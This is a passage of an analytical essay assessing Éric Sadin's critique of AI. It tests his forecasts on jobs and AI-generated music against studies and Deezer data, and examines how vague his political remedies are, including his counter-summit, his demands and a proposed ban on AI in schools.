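Studies from around that time differ on how much had changed. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption of the American job market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fall is a serious warning for people starting their careers, but it is not an apocalypse. Both studies came before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are of little use for predicting what happens next. His claim that no new jobs will replace the lost ones would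 take years to test, since new occupations have usually been slow to emerge.

However, one of his supporting figures, that more than 70% of the world's jobs are in services, is wrong. The share is that high in France and other rich countries, but International Labour Organization estimates put it at roughly half worldwide. Hundreds of millions of people work in farming, and a chatbot won't replace them in the way he describes. The error supports Díaz Rodríguez's complaint that Sadin focuses too much on France, and Arroyo's remark that he does not consider how differently digital technology affects unequal societies.

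Sadin's forecast of a "hurricane" in office work also conflicts with his description of the models, since it can come true only if they do much more than he says. A program that only supplied the most common next word could not do the work of a translator or an accountant, so employers would not replace staff with it.

His third forecast was that everyone would eventually generate their own fiction, series and music to suit their tastes. He called the last "self musique", and had already noted that AI-made tracks were flooding platforms such as Spotify. Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects and labels such tracks, confirm the flood. In August 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads. That November, Deezer (2025) reported over 50,000, or more than 34%. The count had reached nearly 75,000 by April 2026,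 according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams as AI Music Uploads Reach Millions* (2026). In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer put it at nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

In the October figures, AI tracks still account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which generally means that bots played the tracks to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026) gives 8% as the fraudulent share across the whole catalogue. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce that share. Even so, most of these uploads seem to come from people trying to make money from music that hardly anyone plays, rather than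 from a public that makes songs for its own pleasure.

Deezer's figures don't entirely rule out Sadin's forecast, because they don't count songs that people generate and play only in the app that made them. That kind of listening is much closer to what Sadin had in mind. But Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public in 2025 that he had looked for signs of a new musical scene, or of young people switching to AI music, and had found neither.

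## Whether his political remedies are too vague

Sadin's proposed remedies have changed over the years, from scattered acts of refusal to a numbered list of demands. Most of his political critics wrote before the list appeared.

### What he has proposed

In his 2018 book on AI, Sadin declined to propose a grand alternative. He argued that Silicon Valley had won the battle of ideas with a utopia, and that a rival utopia would not stop it. He wanted people to act "on the ground, where things take place". Sutherland finds that nearly all the examples in four of Sadin's books are refusals, in work, education, law and other fields, and that they bypass representative politics. Sadin thought that "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" could defeat the assault on human autonomy.

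Sadin's formula depends heavily on the word "cumulative", but doesn't explain how people get from individual refusal to collective change. It covers both an applicant who loses a job by turning down an automated interview and a union that changes how the company hires by getting the interview scrapped for everybody. Sutherland likewise objects that Sadin leaves out the negotiations and channels through which a refusal becomes more than a heroic gesture.

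*Faire sécession* (2021) is more definite. According to Ouellet, Sadin rules out three familiar answers: a greener welfare state with citizens' assemblies, insurrection, and a return to national sovereignty. He proposes instead to "institutionnaliser l'alternatif" (institutionalise the alternative), by spending public money to help people form collectives that take charge of their own affairs. Ouellet compares these to the *zones à défendre*, sites that French activists occupy to block projects such as airports. The underlying idea comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that politics begins when the people affected by a problem take it up themselves. Sadin also briefly suggests taxing financial transactions and the profits of large companies, starting with the digital giants.

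When the book came out in Spanish, Yaccar (2023) reported in Página/12 that Sadin thought people had reduced political action to voting and expressing themselves "pathologically" on social media. He blamed their "indolence" as well as the powerful, and called on people to mobilise "our own forces".

Sadin tried something of the kind in February 2025, when he held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde in Paris. About 400 metres away, heads of state and technology executives were meeting at the Grand Palais for an AI summit hosted by the French presidency. The French art publication QdA names Éric Barbier, the generative AI specialist at the journalists' union SNJ, as his co-organiser. Nouvelhay's *Un contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025) announced about twenty speakers, including teachers, translators, dubbing actors, animators and trade unionists, and said that Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of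 Paris, was expected to attend. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025), a statement of support from French artists' unions, gave the counter-summit's aims as opening a democratic debate to the trades concerned and describing what AI was already doing to people and their work.

Sadin told Libération that the testimony had shown employers treating people as a mere item in the accounts, and he called the day a world first. After its momentum faded, he wrote a practical guide consisting of seven demands he considers non-negotiable and seven types of action.

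The charge of vagueness now depends largely on those fourteen demands, which Sadin did not list in the interview. Navarro's review in À contretemps mentions them without naming any, and L'échappée's announcement calls the book a manifesto but doesn't list them either. It does describe a last chapter called "Pour un luddisme de notre temps" (For a Luddism of Our Time), after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The contents page of the Spanish edition lists no such chapter and ends with a conclusion called "Nuestra conciencia en acciones" (Our Conscience in Actions).

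None of this makes the items themselves vague. But a teacher or union official who read only the interview or the review would have learned that there are seven demands and that time is short, without learning what to demand. That is a serious practical weakness in a guide meant to restart a movement within two or three years. A movement also needs more than a list of demands, including an organisation, some money and a date for the next meeting.

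### Who would carry it out

Ouellet doubts that the proposals in *Faire sécession* together offer a way out of the situation Sadin had described a year earlier in *L'Ère de l'individu tyran*, though he doesn't object to them individually. In that earlier book, Sadin complained that digital technology had produced people who "font sécession plutôt que société" (secede instead of forming a society). Ouellet asks how such people could rebuild a society by seceding again. He sees the same impasse in Herbert Marcuse, the German-American philosopher who thought consumer society had absorbed nearly all opposition and who hoped for a "Great Refusal".

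Sadin could answer that withdrawing from society alone, with a phone, differs from leaving an institution together with one's neighbours. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes it harder to assume that the collectives will form, since somebody has to persuade isolated and resentful people to join them.

Ouellet finds no social classes in Sadin's analysis and wonders whether the collectives are supposed to form out of general goodwill, without any conflict. In practice, a collective that wants to keep a village post office open has different interests from one that wants to keep delivery vans off its streets, and both would apply for the same public money. Ouellet also finds no account of the state that would provide this money. Sadin admits that the collectives need public authority, but he regards conventional politicians as cut off from real life and doesn't examine the institutions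 they run. Ouellet thinks only the nation-state is strong enough to confront global technology companies, and ends by asking which "Sujet", or political actor, would carry out Sadin's project.

Ouellet has his own political commitments, and he recommends *L'indépendance et la justice climatique* in place of Sadin's book. A reader who doesn't share his faith in the nation-state can still accept his point about money. A programme that relies on taxes and grants needs a government willing to impose the taxes and pay the grants, and Sadin does not say how people would get such a government.

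Occhuzzi reaches a similar conclusion from the Spanish edition of *L'Ère de l'individu tyran*. In his reading, Sadin sees only atomised individuals who sometimes happen to meet in the street, and so expects revolts to make countries ungovernable but never to become collective projects. Occhuzzi replies that Sadin's own examples, such as Tahrir Square in Cairo and the French yellow vests, involved organisation, and that even flat-earthers hold meetings. He also quotes a passage where Sadin divides people into those who are satisfied with the present order and those who reject it. Sadin writes there that nobody could gather the reasons for this rejection into a catalogue to guide a policy. Five years later, Sadin ended a book with something very like a catalogue. The two positions are compatible, because people who object for different reasons can still make the same demand, but the change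 is considerable and partly answers Occhuzzi's objection.

The sharpest political criticism came from David Forest, in the French law journal Dalloz IP/IT in 2019. Sutherland quotes him as saying that Sadin has little good to say about libertarianism but offers no prospect beyond leaving people "to conduct their own affairs", and so "unwittingly leads us back to the anti-political discourse of big tech". Forest has a point about the resemblance. In 1996 the American internet campaigner John Perry Barlow told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, where people would settle matters among themselves. Sadin wants people to govern themselves for different purposes, but he too expects little from parliaments.

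Forest was writing about Sadin's 2018 position, and his objection is weaker against what followed, since public funding and a tax on large companies are not libertarian ideas. The counter-summit also suggested a possible answer to Ouellet's question about who would act, because it brought together a journalists' union and people from several threatened trades. Unions have members, funds and the right to strike, so the charge that nobody would carry out Sadin's politics would be much harder to sustain if he had built it around them.

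The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 shows what this can achieve. After 148 days, the studios signed a contract under which they cannot require a writer to use AI, and must tell writers when material they hand over was machine-generated. The contract also helps answer Sutherland's question of how anyone could tell a genuinely free act from one that the system merely permits, if Sadin is right that digital systems now form a universal condition of life. The studios did permit the writers' terms by signing them, but they had resisted for months, and afterwards they could no longer do something they had been free to do before. That is enough for political purposes, whether or not the writers were free in some deeper sense. Sadin would have to give up full autonomy as the standard, though, since the writers went on working for the same studios.

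### Who is pushing the technology

A remedy also needs a target, and Sadin has named different ones. In a 2023 talk reported by IHU Unisinos, he said that "certain engineers disconnected from reality" should not hold the key to humanity's destiny. In its 2025 announcement, L'échappée similarly blames the views of engineers and the boundless ambition of the technology "empire", although a publisher's advertisement is not the best evidence of what an author thinks.

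That same October, Sadin gave Libération a more careful account, in which the interests of four groups converge. Technology companies want profits. Politicians support these companies because they imagine that digital innovation is capitalism's bright future. Businesses and public institutions use the systems to cut costs, and billions of individuals find that the systems make life easier and keep them entertained. He therefore rejects the word "technofascism". Fascism, he said, requires an authoritarian state that imposes a single order, and he sees nothing of the kind here.

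This account answers Sutherland's doubts about a single shared purpose. It is also more useful to anyone planning a campaign, because each group can be pressured in different ways. Voters can remove a politician, and employees can bargain with an employer who wants to cut costs, but neither method works on a person who simply likes using a chatbot. Sadin appeals to that person's conscience. He has reproached anticapitalists who use ChatGPT, and in his November 2026 interview with Perfil he extended the reproach to users who refuse to fly.

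The comparison with flying is a good one, but it also shows the limits of refusal as a method. People who give up flying reduce emissions a little, but this does not change airports, fuel taxes or other people's business travel. Sutherland asks who the "we" in Sadin's books is. The four-group account makes that question harder to answer, because the contented users are both one of the forces behind the technology and the people who are supposed to refuse it.

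Sadin sometimes writes about a much larger force instead of the four groups. Navarro quotes a passage from *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* about an all-knowing force that will shape people's acts, thoughts and relationships. Sadin calls it "LE POUVOIR TOTAL" (total power) and says it belongs to no known order. Navarro wonders whether it is the order of *la technique*, in Ellul's sense, grown to a morbid maturity. On either description, it is hard to see what a union or a parliament could do about it. Sadin's politics works much better with the four groups because they have offices, budgets and elections.

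He is also vague about governments' own use of AI. Perfil reports that he contrasted Argentine president Javier Milei's project for an "agentic state" with the passion for other people that he considers Argentines' greatest quality. That answer would be little help to an official deciding whether software should process benefit claims.

### Whether he still believes in it

Navarro, who admires Sadin, devotes half a sentence to the demands in À contretemps. He suspects that Sadin no longer believes in them because everything is going too fast and too far, and he points to the introduction's pessimism about recovering lost faculties.

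This is only a reader's impression, and Sadin spent the following autumn promoting the book's argument in Spain and Argentina, which counts against it. But his recent statements give it some support. In La Nación, Fernández Irusta reports him attacking a generation of adults that "abandons its children" to generative AI. As when he told Verdú that he regretted the lack of a ban, he assigns blame without saying what anyone should do next.

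Navarro doesn't offer a programme either. His title comes from Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who said in 2002 that people who refuse to merge with machines will become the chimpanzees of the future. Navarro ends by imagining these chimpanzees in the last trees of the savannah, baring their backsides at smart cameras.

### Trying out a ban

Governments could enact some of what Sadin now asks for. His introduction to the 2025 book reproaches politicians for not calling for an outright ban on generative AI. Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he warned that the author as a figure could disappear at the start of the 2030s, and proposed an international agreement to protect literary creation. France was a leading supporter of one such treaty, UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity, which lets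 states protect their own film and book industries.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with a chapter called "La grande illusion de la régulation" (The Great Illusion of Regulation), because a ban is a regulation and needs the same laws and inspectors. Sadin could reply that regulators usually accept a product and curb its excesses, whereas he wants to keep it out. European law already does some of both. Since 2 February 2025, eight days before his counter-summit, the EU's AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

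His easiest demand to test is the ban on generative AI in schools that he called for in Buenos Aires. The French parliament could enact one, as it did for mobile phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018. The education ministry would have to change its 2025 guidelines, which let pupils use generative AI in class from about the age of thirteen under a teacher's supervision.

Teachers could enforce the ban fairly easily in the classroom, where they can see who is writing. Nobody can check this at home, and programs that claim to detect machine-written text make too many mistakes to justify punishing a child. So the ban would work only if schools stopped marking essays written at home and had pupils write them in class. That would take hours away from other lessons, and anyone seriously proposing the ban would have to say which ones.

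To find out whether the ban helped, the ministry could introduce it in some districts, chosen at random, three years before the others, and have every pupil write the same essay each year, by hand and without help. If Sadin is right that children who hand over their writing lose the ability to write, the pupils under the ban should come to write better than the rest. If they wrote no better after three years, the ban would not be doing what he wants.

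The ministry should also compare pupils by their parents' income and education. A child whose parents are teachers can still get help with an essay plan at home, but for some children the chatbot may be the only help available in the evening. If these children's results fell while the others' rose, parliament would have to pay for homework tutors or reconsider the ban.
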